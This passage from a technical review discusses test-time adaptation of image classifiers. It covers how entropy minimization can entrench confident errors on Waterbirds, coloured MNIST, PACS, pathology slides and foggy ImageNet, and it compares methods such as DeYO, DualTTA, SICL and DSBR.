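The background can explain the reversal, because in this group it points to the wrong class. A strong background cue dominates the score, so the prediction is confident and wrong. When the cue is faint, the bird's shape has more influence, and the prediction is less certain but more often right. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction fit this account. Among extremely confident predictions, the correct ones drew mainly on the bird and the wrong ones relatively more on the background.

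A second measurement is the average of the error rates among the most trusted 1% of images, the most trusted 2%, and so on up to 100%. A good confidence measure ranks the mistakes last, so its average is low. A random ranking would score about the group's overall error rate, which is 35.1% for the source model. Ranking by entropy scored 56.30%, so entropy appears to be considerably worse than chance in this group.

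Lee, Jung and colleagues also tested eight variants of their own method on Waterbirds, each with and without the entropy filter. The variants differed in their sample weights and in whether they used a second filter. Adding the entropy filter lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.0 points, so the uncertain images it discards were apparently useful.

### When a sample is harmful

The explanation that Lee, Jung and colleagues give starts from a linear classifier. Let v be the list of an image's features, each between 0 and 1, and let θ be the weights. The score is z = θ·v, and the predicted class ŷ is its sign, +1 or −1. Multiplying the entropy gradient for a single score, −z p(1 − p), by v gives the gradient for the weights, so a step with learning rate η changes them by

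Δθ = η |z| p(1 − p) ŷ v.

The step moves the weights along ŷv, the predicted sign times the feature vector. Confidence affects only its length.

Now let d be the average feature vector of class +1 in the target data minus that of class −1. The gap between the average scores of the two classes is θ·d. One step on the sample changes this gap by

η |z| p(1 − p) (ŷ v·d).

All the factors before the bracket are positive, so the sign depends on ŷ v·d. Lee, Jung and colleagues call a sample harmful if this product is negative, because adapting on it brings the two classes closer together.

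For example, let +1 stand for waterbirds, and give each image one feature for a waterbird-like shape and one for a watery background. A sample has shape 0.2 and background 0.9, and the model predicts +1. Suppose that the background has reversed in the target data, so that the class difference d is (0.5, −0.4). Then

ŷ v·d = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = 0.10 − 0.36 = −0.26,

and the sample is harmful. With weights of 3 on shape and 2 on background, its score is 2.4 and its confidence 92%. A step with η = 1 raises the shape weight by 0.04 and the background weight by 0.16, and the gap between the classes shrinks from 0.70 to 0.65. With other positive weights, the same sample could have a confidence of 60% or 99.9%. This would change the size of the step, but the product would still be −0.26. No entropy threshold can separate harmful samples from helpful ones on this basis.

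The sample's own label does not appear in the condition either. If the image shows a waterbird on water, the prediction is correct, but the sample is still harmful because the model is right for the wrong reason. A filter that removed every wrong prediction would still let such samples through. A landbird with shape 0.9 and background 0.2 that the model mistakes for a waterbird has a product of +0.37, so adapting on this mistake widens the gap. No test-time method can apply the condition itself, because computing d requires labels.

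The condition fits the reversed colours better than the Waterbirds backgrounds. In the Waterbirds target data, the background has no correlation with the class, so its entry in d is zero. The sample above then has a product of +0.10, and the gap widens slightly. But the step still adds 4.5 times as much to the background weight as to the shape weight. For example, it raises the score of a landbird on water with shape 0.1 and background 0.9 by 0.15, toward the wrong class. Worst-group accuracy can therefore fall while the gap between the class averages widens, because an uninformative feature increases the spread within each class and the condition measures only the averages.

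### Shuffling patches to find predictions based on shape

If confidence cannot reveal what a prediction rests on, changing the image might. Lee, Jung and colleagues named their method DeYO, for Destroy Your Object. It assumes that an object's shape is a reliable cue, and it measures how much each prediction depends on that shape:

1. Predict the class of the image and compute the entropy. Skip the image if its entropy is above a threshold.
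2. Cut the image into a grid of patches, four by four in the standard setting, and shuffle them. This breaks up the shape of the object but keeps colours and local texture.
3. Predict again, and measure how far the probability of the originally predicted class has dropped.
4. Skip the image if the drop is below a second threshold.
5. Minimize entropy on the remaining images, with more weight on those that have low entropy and a large drop.

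Suppose the model classifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird with 98% confidence. The shuffled image still consists of patches of forest, and the model still predicts landbird with 95% confidence. Confidence drops by only 3 percentage points, so DeYO leaves the image out, although an entropy filter would have ranked it among the best. If confidence had dropped to 30%, the prediction would have depended on the bird's shape, and DeYO would have kept the image.

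On these two benchmarks, Lee, Jung and colleagues required shuffling to lower the probability by more than 0.5. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, such a drop leaves it below 0.5, so the shuffled image falls into the other class. They switched off the entropy threshold for coloured MNIST. The extra prediction adds little computing time. Adapting to 50,000 ImageNet-C images took 114 seconds, compared with 86 for Tent.

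DeYO reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.39% on coloured MNIST and 73.92% on Waterbirds, up from 20.05% and 64.90% for the source model. It was the only method in the comparison that improved the worst group on either benchmark, and it also had the highest averages, 78.24% and 87.42%. Because Tent and DeYO update the same normalization parameters by minimizing entropy, most of the difference of about 20 points between them on Waterbirds must come from which samples they use and how they weight them. (DeYO also used a learning rate five times as high there, to make up for the many samples it skips.)

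The advantage is much smaller on ordinary corruptions. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, DeYO averaged 48.6% accuracy and EATA 47.8%. The drop still helped separate correct predictions from wrong ones there. Among low-entropy predictions on images with Gaussian noise, the source model was right 49.1% of the time when the drop was large and 33.5% of the time otherwise.

Nguyen Phuong and colleagues found that about 68% of the predictions EATA selected on coloured MNIST were correct, compared with 62% for SAR and 77% for DeYO. Almost a quarter of the predictions DeYO reinforced were therefore wrong. EATA and SAR lowered accuracy even though most of the predictions they reinforced were correct. This fits the point that correctness alone does not make a sample helpful, but the percentages don't show which cue each prediction relied on.

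### Later methods on the same benchmarks

Methods from 2025 and 2026 improve on DeYO by small margins. The table compares worst-group accuracy within each paper, because the source models differ.

| Method | Benchmark | Source model | DeYO | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hi-Vec with DeYO | Coloured MNIST | 20.05 | 67.39 | 68.62 |
| DualTTA | Coloured MNIST | 20.14 | 65.59 | 68.82 |
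| DualTTA | Waterbirds | 62.90 | 71.98 | 72.53 |
| NCTTA | Waterbirds | 70.87 | 75.65 | 76.56 |

*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) introduces Hi-Vec, which replaces the network's final layer with several layers of increasing width and, for each batch, adapts the one that needs the smallest change. Hi-Vec can be combined with other methods. With DeYO's sample selection, it reached the 68.62% in the table. With SAR's selection by entropy, it scored 15.68% on coloured MNIST and 55.61% on Waterbirds, below the 21.02% and 60.31% that a hierarchical model of the same kind scored without adaptation. The new architecture therefore did not stop adaptation from lowering the scores when samples were selected by entropy.

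DualTTA, the method of Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, adds a second test to the shuffling. It slightly alters the average and spread of features in an early layer, which changes the image's style but not its content. A trustworthy prediction should persist after this change but not after the shuffling. DualTTA minimizes entropy on samples whose predictions behave this way. When the opposite happens, it maximizes entropy, which makes the model less certain of answers that are probably wrong.

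The second part targets entrenched errors directly, but it raised DualTTA's average accuracy on coloured MNIST only from 80.65% to 82.12%. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues also added entropy maximization to EATA, using EATA's own criteria to pick the suspect samples. This raised average accuracy from 60.65% to 62.31%, still below the unadapted model's 63.46%.

NCTTA, from Chen, Du and colleagues, compares an image's features with the classifier's weights and does not use shuffling. The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector per class, and in a well-trained network the features of an image point in nearly the same direction as the vector of its class. Under distribution shift, the features of misclassified images move toward the vector of a wrong class. NCTTA picks likely classes by combining the model's confidence with how close the features are to each vector, then pulls the features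 toward the classes it picked. It also filters by entropy. NCTTA scores 0.9 points higher than DeYO, but DeYO's score has a reported spread of 2.2, so this evidence does not show a clear difference between them.

This result is surprising because nothing in NCTTA distinguishes a bird from its background. When the background has pulled the features toward the wrong class, both the confidence and the closeness should favour that class. Chen, Du and colleagues show that the method works on Waterbirds but do not explain why it helps the worst group. Their result suggests that a method can improve worst-group accuracy on this benchmark without testing for shape, at least when it starts from a stronger source model.

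### Whether shape is the reliable cue

DeYO's success on the two benchmarks depends on its designers' assumption that shuffling an image's patches removes the contribution of every reliable feature and leaves the misleading ones untouched. Both benchmarks were built in a way that nearly satisfies this assumption, because the class depends on the shape of a digit or a bird, and the misleading cue is a colour or a background that survives the shuffling.

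Lee, Jung and colleagues tried other ways of altering the image in step 2. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for each, which shows how much the method of alteration matters.

| Alteration | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that preserve shape, such as rotation and contrast | 4.19 | 60.75 |
| Shuffling single pixels | 50.78 | 64.17 |
| Covering the centre of the image | 62.06 | 74.96 |
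| Shuffling patches | 65.51 | 74.18 |

When the alterations preserved shape, DeYO did worse than the source model on both benchmarks, and even worse than Tent on coloured MNIST. With such alterations, a large drop in the predicted label's probability shows only that the prediction is fragile. Shuffling single pixels destroys both the bird and the background, so a drop doesn't show which one the model was using. Covering the centre works well on Waterbirds because the birds are in the middle of the picture, but it would be less useful for objects that are near the edge or very large.

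The same score also helps during training. For Waterbirds, Lee, Jung and colleagues trained a source model normally for 50 epochs, then for 150 more on only the images whose drop exceeded 0.2. Worst-group accuracy after DeYO rose from 74.18% to 77.66%. After Tent it rose from 52.90% to 58.72%, which is still below the 64.90% of the ordinary source model without adaptation.

Unlabelled images are not enough to confirm that shape is the right cue. If the task were to name the habitat, the bird would be the spurious feature, and DeYO would still favour predictions that depend on the bird. Lee, Jung and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem. When a model correctly recognizes an object by a local detail, shuffling the patches leaves that detail intact, so the probability of the predicted label drops only slightly and DeYO discards a useful sample.

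Nguyen Phuong and colleagues tested DeYO on Office-Home, where shape has no such privileged role. The dataset contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and product photographs. Accuracy averaged 59.14% without adaptation, 59.08% with DeYO and 61.08% with plain Tent, so filtering samples gave accuracy two points lower than using all of them. When they audited the selected samples, which included drawings, they also found that DeYO had kept many wrong predictions.

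They also removed each of DualTTA's two tests in turn. On coloured MNIST, whose designers made colour the misleading cue, removing the shuffling test, which tests for shape, lowered average accuracy from 82.12% to 74.63%, while removing the style test lowered it only to 79.17%. The style test mattered more on Office-Home, where the images differ mainly in style. Removing it lowered accuracy from 61.51% to 59.70%, while removing the shuffling test lowered it only to 61.20%.

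## Texture and drawing style as misleading cues

Waterbirds and coloured MNIST each contain a deliberately chosen misleading cue, so the likely source of a model's mistakes is known. The cue is harder to identify when a model trained on photographs is used on cartoons or sketches. One cue that researchers have long suspected is texture, such as fur, scales or wood grain.

### The cue-conflict test

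Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks, then the standard image classifiers, recognize objects by texture or by shape. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. All four networks had classified the original object and texture images correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" had already recognized the cat in its original image.

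The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, chose the texture 77.9% of the time. The other three networks chose texture 57% to 83% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. This network chose shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the one trained on the original photographs, so the preference depended at least partly on the training images.

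This result suggests how adaptation might fail when the drawing style changes. If a painting's brushwork resembled the texture of another class, the network could be confidently wrong, and entropy minimization would strengthen the mistake. But this explanation assumes that the network relies mainly on texture, which later work disputes.

### How the critics measured it

In the cue-conflict images, texture fills the background as well as the object. When *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) covered the texture outside the object's outline, ResNet-50's shape choices rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) likewise found that every model tested made more shape choices as the background texture became less prominent.

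*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections. The repainted surfaces also carry colour and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may rest on those instead. People in the original study answered by clicking icons that showed each object's shape, which may have nudged them toward shape.

In their own experiment, they weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs by smoothing away fine texture, removing colour, or cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the patches. The table gives the accuracy that remained as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered images.

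| Alteration | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texture smoothed | 80 | 87 | 98 |
| Colour removed | 92 | 95 | 100 |
| Patches shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | 83 | 94 | 97 |
| Patches shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | 28 | 62 | 76 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts, which the finer grid destroys. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because their smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture in place, while shuffling removed most of the measured shape and introduced artificial edges. Still, a network that recognized objects mainly by texture should have lost much less accuracy on the shuffled patches. The result also depends on the training data. Networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy from smoothing, and most of those trained on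 medical images lost a lot when colour was removed.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the score itself because it is a ratio, so a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores the same as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so the original score describes a minority of their answers. On a new set of images that presents each cue separately and makes both about equally recognizable, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

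The 2018 observation still holds for the images it came from. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that the cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the prediction when shape and texture conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

### What the dispute changes for adaptation

We can no longer attribute a confident mistake on a drawing to texture just because the model is a convolutional network trained on photographs. A pencil sketch of an elephant has almost no skin texture, so the network may simply be missing a cue it normally uses, rather than following a texture that points to the wrong class. In the linear classifier used to explain harmful samples on Waterbirds, each update changes a weight in proportion to that feature's value in the image. If the same holds here, adapting on the sketch would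 barely change the weight on skin texture. Adaptation could more plausibly reinforce texture cues on paintings, because brushwork has its own texture.

The dispute also affects methods that use patch shuffling to test for shape, such as DeYO. Its standard four-by-four grid lies between the two grids in the table, and the basic ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy on one of these and 28% on the other. The modern version of the same architecture loses far less. A fixed threshold for the drop in confidence may therefore select quite different samples depending on the grid and the model's training.

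### An audit of the samples selected as reliable

PACS is a benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues trained a model on one style, adapted it to the others, and used the true labels to check the samples that DeYO selected. They report that DeYO used 28% of the PACS test samples, but "only 15% were correctly predicted".

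Both percentages must be shares of all test samples, because if 15% were a share of the selected ones, it would contradict the same passage's statement that about 60–70% of selected predictions were correct. As shares of all samples, they imply that 54% of the selected predictions were right and 46% were wrong. The chart gives slightly different figures for PACS, with 20% of all samples selected and correct, about 10% selected and wrong, and 70% unused. About two-thirds of the selected predictions would then be correct, which fits the 60–70% range better. With either set of figures, DeYO made the model more confident in a large number of mistakes.

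DeYO's accuracy on all PACS images was 75%, higher than its accuracy on the selected images by either count. If the audit covered every combination of styles, choosing images at random would have given a set with fewer wrong predictions. On Office-Home, the other benchmark with several styles, 63% of DeYO's selected predictions were correct, as were 59% of SAR's and 49% of EATA's. EATA was 52% accurate on the full set, so its selected predictions were no more accurate than average there either. This may be partly because EATA also skips images whose outputs resemble recent ones, which could remove easy examples.

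Even so, adaptation did not lower average accuracy on PACS:

| Method | PACS accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 72.34 |
| EATA | 72.46 |
| SAR | 73.26 |
| Tent | 74.96 |
| DeYO | 75.16 |
| DualTTA | 76.02 |

As on Waterbirds, some of Tent's gain may come from renormalizing with batch statistics, which the comparison does not measure separately. The averages could also hide losses in particular classes. But they show that adaptation can improve results overall even when many of the selected predictions are wrong, because the shared parameters also respond to the correct ones.

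### Raising entropy on suspect samples

DualTTA, a method by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, combines a shuffling test with a style test. It treats a prediction as likely correct if shuffling lowers its probability by more than 0.4 and the style change lowers it by less than 0.7. It treats a prediction as likely wrong if shuffling lowers its probability by less than 0.4 and the style change lowers it by more than 0.7. It ignores the remaining samples, including those where both drops are below their thresholds.

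For the suspect samples, DualTTA's loss subtracts half their weighted entropy, so the update raises their entropy instead of lowering it. With two classes, this pushes a wrong prediction back half as strongly as Tent would reinforce it, before applying a weight that is larger for more confident samples. The push disappears at an even split, so on its own it can make the model undecided but can't move it to the correct class. Any correction has to come from other samples through the shared parameters.

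The sorting worked reasonably well on 50,000 ImageNet-C images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels bright or dark. Of the predictions marked as likely correct, 71% were right, and of those marked as likely wrong, 82% were wrong. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because mistakes are common on these images, with two unadapted models in the same paper misclassifying 78% and 64% of them.

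Raising entropy improved DualTTA's accuracy on PACS by only 0.5 points, from 75.52% to 76.02%. The same step added 0.5 points to DeYO and 1.0 to EATA. The style test mattered more. Without it, DualTTA scored 74.48%, below plain Tent, while removing the shuffling test lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The largest gain for a single pair of styles was 7.02 points, when the model moved from photographs to sketches. But DualTTA did worse than EATA on ImageNet-C, averaging 41.8% against 45.4%, with a ResNet-50 that normalizes each image separately from the rest of the batch.

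### How confidence can get worse while accuracy improves

A model is calibrated if predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort N predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) |acc_k − conf_k|,

where bin k holds n_k predictions with accuracy acc_k and average confidence conf_k.

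Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images. It is 90% confident on half of them and gets 450 right, and 50% confident on the other half and gets 250 right. Its accuracy is 70% and its calibration error is zero. After adaptation it gets 760 right, but it is 97% confident on every image. Accuracy has risen by 6 points and calibration error by 21. A user could have sent the doubtful half to a human before adaptation, but can no longer use confidence to find the 240 wrong answers.

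The calibration error doesn't measure this loss of information. If the model had been 99% confident on the easier half and 95% on the harder half, the error could still be 21 points, but the easier half would still rank higher and a simple rescaling could restore useful probabilities.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that calibration error tripled as Tent adapted to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, which they attribute to growing overconfidence. They do not report accuracy alongside this measurement. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* reports that, on the same corruption, Tent reached 74.4% accuracy, and 76.4% when the noise returned later in the stream, while normalization alone stayed at 72.5% both times. These results come from different experiments, but they suggest that accuracy and overconfidence rose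 together.

Better evidence comes from *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which measured both error rate and calibration error on ImageNet-C. Tent cut the error rate from 55.8% to 51.0% but raised calibration error from 5.3% to 12.6%. The paper's own method had an error rate of 39.2% and a calibration error of 8.7%, so higher accuracy doesn't require calibration as poor as Tent's.

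Heavier corruption makes the problem worse. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) found that entropy minimization raised confidence at every level of corruption, and faster at higher levels. Nam and colleagues computed Tent's calibration error separately for right and wrong predictions and found that both errors rose with severity. For wrong predictions, the error equals their average confidence, because their accuracy is zero. For right ones, it is how far their average confidence falls short of 100%. As corruption became more severe, confidence therefore rose for wrong predictions and fell for right ones, which made it a poorer guide to correctness.

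Models adapted with Tent are not always overconfident. In *MIRA*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used Tent to adapt two networks to the same foggy ImageNet photographs. ResNet-34's confidence stayed above its accuracy throughout, while EfficientNet-B0's confidence stayed below its accuracy.

### Whether a prediction survives a change of style

Nam and colleagues propose replacing the model's stated confidence with a test of how stable its prediction is. Their method, SICL, changes an image's style much as DualTTA does, using the features in the network's first layer:

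1. Add random noise to the mean and spread of each channel to create 20 variants with different styles and the same layout.
2. Count how many variants receive the original prediction. If 18 of 20 do, the initial confidence is 90%.
3. Distort the layout of the features instead, and again count how often the prediction stays the same. If it survives 20% of these distortions, multiply the confidence by 0.8, which gives 72%.

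The third step penalizes a collapsed model, whose answer would stay the same under any change. SICL does not change the network's weights, so by itself it corrects only the reported confidence, not the prediction. On CIFAR-10-C with one corruption at a time, its average calibration error was 7.7%, compared with 13.8% for the best of four other calibration methods. SICL had the lowest error in 63 of 72 settings.

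SICL assumes that style is irrelevant to the class and that the model should use the rest of the image. But a forest behind a waterbird is part of the layout, so a prediction based on the forest should stay the same when the style changes and receive high confidence. SICL is better suited to mistakes caused by colour or surface appearance, though a changed prediction doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

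### How to test whether adaptation reinforces texture

None of these experiments directly shows that entropy minimization strengthens a network's reliance on texture. Geirhos et al., Burgert et al. and Kim, Lee et al. measured which cues models use, but their models were not adapting to new data. Nguyen Phuong et al. and Nam et al. adapted models but did not measure their use of texture. The evidence on drawings shows wrong predictions when style changes, but these errors could come from texture, colour, line or the absence of a familiar cue.

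A direct test would record a network's choices on cue-conflict images before and after it adapts to unlabelled paintings or sketches. A second copy of the network would only update its normalization statistics, to separate the effect of entropy minimization from that of the new statistics. Both copies would have to be frozen before the second round of cue-conflict images, which would otherwise change them.

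Researchers would need to count shape and texture answers separately, for the reason Kim, Lee and colleagues give. Suppose a network identifies the texture in 40% of the images and the shape in 20% before adaptation, and 40% and 10% afterward. Texture's share of the shape and texture answers rises from 67% to 80%, even though the network is no better at recognizing texture. If entropy minimization reinforced the use of texture, the number of texture answers would rise more in the copy that minimized entropy. To connect that rise to entrenched errors, researchers could then smooth the texture in the drawings that the network misclassified with growing confidence, and check whether its confidence in the wrong class falls.

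## Overlapping classes in hospital slides and foggy photographs

A model can become confident in the wrong class without relying on any single cue, such as a background or a texture. A new microscope stain or thick fog changes many features at once and can move images of one class into the region the classifier associates with another, so the model predicts the second class too often. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues argue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that this skew in predicted classes exists before adaptation starts. Entropy minimization then amplifies it until the model gives the same answer for nearly every input.

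### One tumour classifier at two hospitals

The Camelyon dataset contains 455,954 patches cut from microscope images of lymph nodes. They come from five hospitals with different stains, scanners and laboratory procedures, and the task is to tell tumour from normal tissue. Nielen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on patches from hospital 2 and adapted it to unlabelled patches from another hospital by minimizing entropy. They then counted its predictions on a held-out fifth of that hospital's patches.

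| Share of patches in the normal class | True | Predicted before | Predicted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

This version of ResNet-50 normalizes each image separately, so batch statistics play no part, and the whole change comes from entropy minimization.

At hospital 5, half the patches showed tumours, but before adaptation the model labelled only 15% of patches as tumour, so it missed at least 70% of the tumour patches. After adaptation, it missed all of them. At hospital 4, adaptation almost removed the skew in the model's predictions.

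The second example uses photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes. Under moderate noise, no class received more than 0.3% of the predictions after adaptation. Under the heaviest fog, the source model labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser", although only 0.2% showed geysers. After adaptation, the model labelled 99.3% of the images "geyser". Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes photographs resemble the steam around a geyser, but did not test this.

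### How the skew grows

Nielen and colleagues describe a feedback loop:

1. The shift moves some tumour patches' features across the decision boundary, into the normal region. The boundary stays where it was, because adaptation changes only the scales and shifts in the normalization layers.
2. Entropy minimization pushes each patch away from the boundary, on whichever side it lies. Patches with similar features get similar gradients, so the mixed group of normal and displaced tumour patches becomes tighter.
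3. The shared update also carries uncertain tumour patches from the other side into this group.
4. The next update starts with more patches in the dominant class, which pull harder.

A toy example shows how this loop can produce both hospital results. It has 100 patches, half of them tumours, and a positive logit means tumour. The 50 normal patches have logits of −5, so the model is 99% sure they are normal. The new stain has moved 35 tumour patches to −0.5, just inside the normal region, and the other 15 are at +1.5. The model therefore labels 85% of the patches normal, as at hospital 5. The only adjustable number is a shift added to every logit.

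Each patch pulls this shift toward the side it is already on, with strength |z|p(1 − p). The strength is 0.03 for a normal patch, 0.12 for a tumour patch displaced to the normal side and 0.22 for a tumour patch still on the correct side. The pulls toward normal total 5.8 and those toward tumour total 3.4, so a step of size 1 on the average loss lowers every logit by 0.024. The steps get larger, and after about 30 the last 15 tumour patches are also classified as normal.

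Now suppose the stain has displaced only 13 tumour patches, so the model labels 63% of the patches normal, as at hospital 4. The 37 patches still labelled tumour pull with a total strength of 8.3, against 3.2 on the normal side. The logits rise, and the 13 patches return to the correct side in ten steps. With these logits, the outcome changes when the model labels about 78% of the patches normal.

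Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, prove a stricter result for models that label every pixel of an image as object or background. If all pixels start with the same confidence, no higher than about 68%, and a single shift moves all their logits, then any majority, however small, leads to collapse. They add that a majority does not guarantee collapse in general, because pixels can respond differently to the same update. The hospital 4 example recovers for a different reason. Its confident normal patches barely affect the update.

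A related loop occurs when a model learns from its own labels. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) analyses a model that separates two classes with bell-shaped distributions and estimates each class's centre from the samples it has assigned to that class. In such a model, tumour samples labelled as normal pull the estimated centre of the normal class toward the tumour class. At hospital 5, at least 42% of the patches labelled normal were tumours. If these were typical tumour patches, the estimated centre would move 42% of the way to the tumour centre.

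In this model, collapse depends on the true class shares, the distance between the classes, the size of the updates, and the error rate. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a collapsed model cannot recover unless someone resets its parameters.

### Giving each predicted class equal weight

The correction that Nielen and colleagues propose, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), keeps the entropy loss but weights each sample by

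1 / (K × P),

where K is the number of classes and P is the share of predictions that fall in the sample's predicted class. With two classes and shares of 85% and 15%, a patch labelled normal gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and one labelled tumour gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. Each class then has a total weight of one half.

In the toy example, the weights reduce the pull toward normal from 5.8 to 3.4 and raise the pull toward tumour from 3.4 to 11.2. The first step now raises every logit by 0.078 instead of lowering it. After six steps the 35 displaced patches are back on the tumour side, and they stay there even though the weights return to 1.

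The correction works only if the model still classifies some tumour patches correctly. If the 15% of patches labelled tumour were all false alarms, DSBR would give the extra weight to mistakes.

A batch of 64 images is too small for estimating how often a model predicts each of 1,000 classes, so DSBR keeps a running average. After each batch, the new estimate of P is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the share in the current batch. *DELTA* (2023) had already proposed adjusting sample weights based on how often the model predicts each class, because a few dominant classes can otherwise bias the updates.

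Entropy filtering can also stop the loop. The 35 displaced patches are close to the boundary and have the highest entropy in the example. If a filter removes them, the first step raises the logits by 0.017. Nielen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why filters work, but object that the discarded samples may be the most informative.

### Results on medical images

Besides Camelyon, Nielen and colleagues used tumour patches from four organs (Histopantum), normal and abnormal mammograms (MammoBench), and three-dimensional brain scans showing three tumour types (GliomaMRI). The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, for their ResNet models. ROID favours confident and diverse predictions and averages the adapted weights with the original ones. DeYO could not run on the brain scans because it relies on transforming two-dimensional images.

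| Method | Camelyon | Histopantum | MammoBench | GliomaMRI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 87.4 | 86.6 | 59.4 | 42.9 |
| Tent | 87.9 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 44.3 |
| SAR | 87.4 | 86.6 | 59.4 | 44.2 |
| ROID | 94.8 | 87.2 | 56.6 | 44.4 |
| DeYO | 92.7 | 76.1 | 60.9 | – |
| DSBR | 96.5 | 89.9 | 62.7 | 44.0 |

DSBR gained 4.2 points on average over the unadapted models, and ROID gained 1.7. With vision transformers, a different type of image network, the gains were much closer, at 2.6 points for DSBR and 2.3 for ROID.

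Tent's accuracy on Camelyon varies widely between hospitals. Nielen and colleagues adapted from each of the five hospitals to each of the other four, and report that Tent ended near 50%, which is chance, on a substantial fraction of these 20 pairs. With the ResNet, Tent averaged 87.9%, so at most four pairs can have ended near 50%, even if accuracy on all the others was 100%. DSBR did not collapse to chance on any pair.

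SAR's reported scores exactly matched the unadapted model's on three datasets, so it probably hardly adapted. A possible reason is its safeguard against collapse, which restores the original parameters when average entropy falls below a fixed value. With two classes, entropy cannot exceed 0.69, so a confident model that has not collapsed could trigger the reset. Nielen and colleagues kept each method's default settings, so this comparison is a weak test of SAR.

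On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, DSBR reached 48.8% accuracy with the ResNet, compared with 46.8% for ROID, 32.2% for Tent and 31.4% without adaptation. A slower running average, which keeps 99% of the old estimate, raised DSBR's accuracy to 49.7%. The averaging rate mattered much more in some other tests, and users without labelled target data would have no direct way to choose it.

### Displaced classes can still be separable

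Unlike balanced accuracy, ROC-AUC (also called AUROC) does not depend on the decision threshold. Here it measures how well the model ranks tumour patches above normal ones.

| Camelyon, ResNet | Balanced accuracy | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 87.4 | 97.0 |
| Tent | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| DSBR | 96.5 | 98.8 |

Before adaptation, the model already ranked tumour above normal in 97% of comparisons (an AUC of 97%), so the two classes' scores were mostly separate and many of the mistakes came from a badly placed threshold. If the scores had two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 91%. Moving the threshold might have achieved part of DSBR's gain without changing the network, but Nielen and colleagues did not include this comparison.

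Tent worsened the ranking but slightly raised balanced accuracy. Nielen and colleagues attribute such losses to the entropy objective itself rather than to any particular method that uses it.

A larger benchmark found almost no harm from Tent on similar images. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on five networks, using images from the Camelyon hospitals and a dataset of colorectal tissue. Averaged over the networks and datasets, Tent raised AUC by 0.001 and changed calibration error by less than 0.001.

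The calibration result is stronger evidence against a skew toward normal than the AUC result, which cannot rule one out alone because AUC does not depend on the threshold. A model that confidently labels every patch normal when half are tumours has a calibration error near 50%, so collapse must have been rare in these runs.

The source data may explain the difference. Bahumanya and colleagues trained their models for the Camelyon tests on an earlier dataset, which came from two hospitals according to *WILDS* (2020). Nielen and colleagues trained each model on data from one hospital, and those models may have started with larger skews. Bahumanya and colleagues also adapted to only 15,000 patches per hospital, which gave any feedback loop less time to develop.

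### Is the skew the root cause?

We can't answer this question by comparing the two hospitals, because the model started with both a larger skew and a lower accuracy at hospital 5. The predicted shares in the first table limit its accuracy to at most 65% there and 87% at hospital 4. (Nielen and colleagues list 64% and 92% elsewhere. Since 92% is above the limit, the figures for hospital 4 must come from different versions of the model.) A low starting accuracy could lead to collapse in some other way.

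The experiments with DSBR are better evidence, because they change how much each predicted class contributes to the updates and keep the objective, network and images the same. In one run with foggy photographs, Tent's predictions collapsed into a single class within a few hundred batches. DSBR started from the same skew but spread its predictions over all the classes by the second half of the run. This shows that the loop in that case depended on one predicted class dominating the updates.

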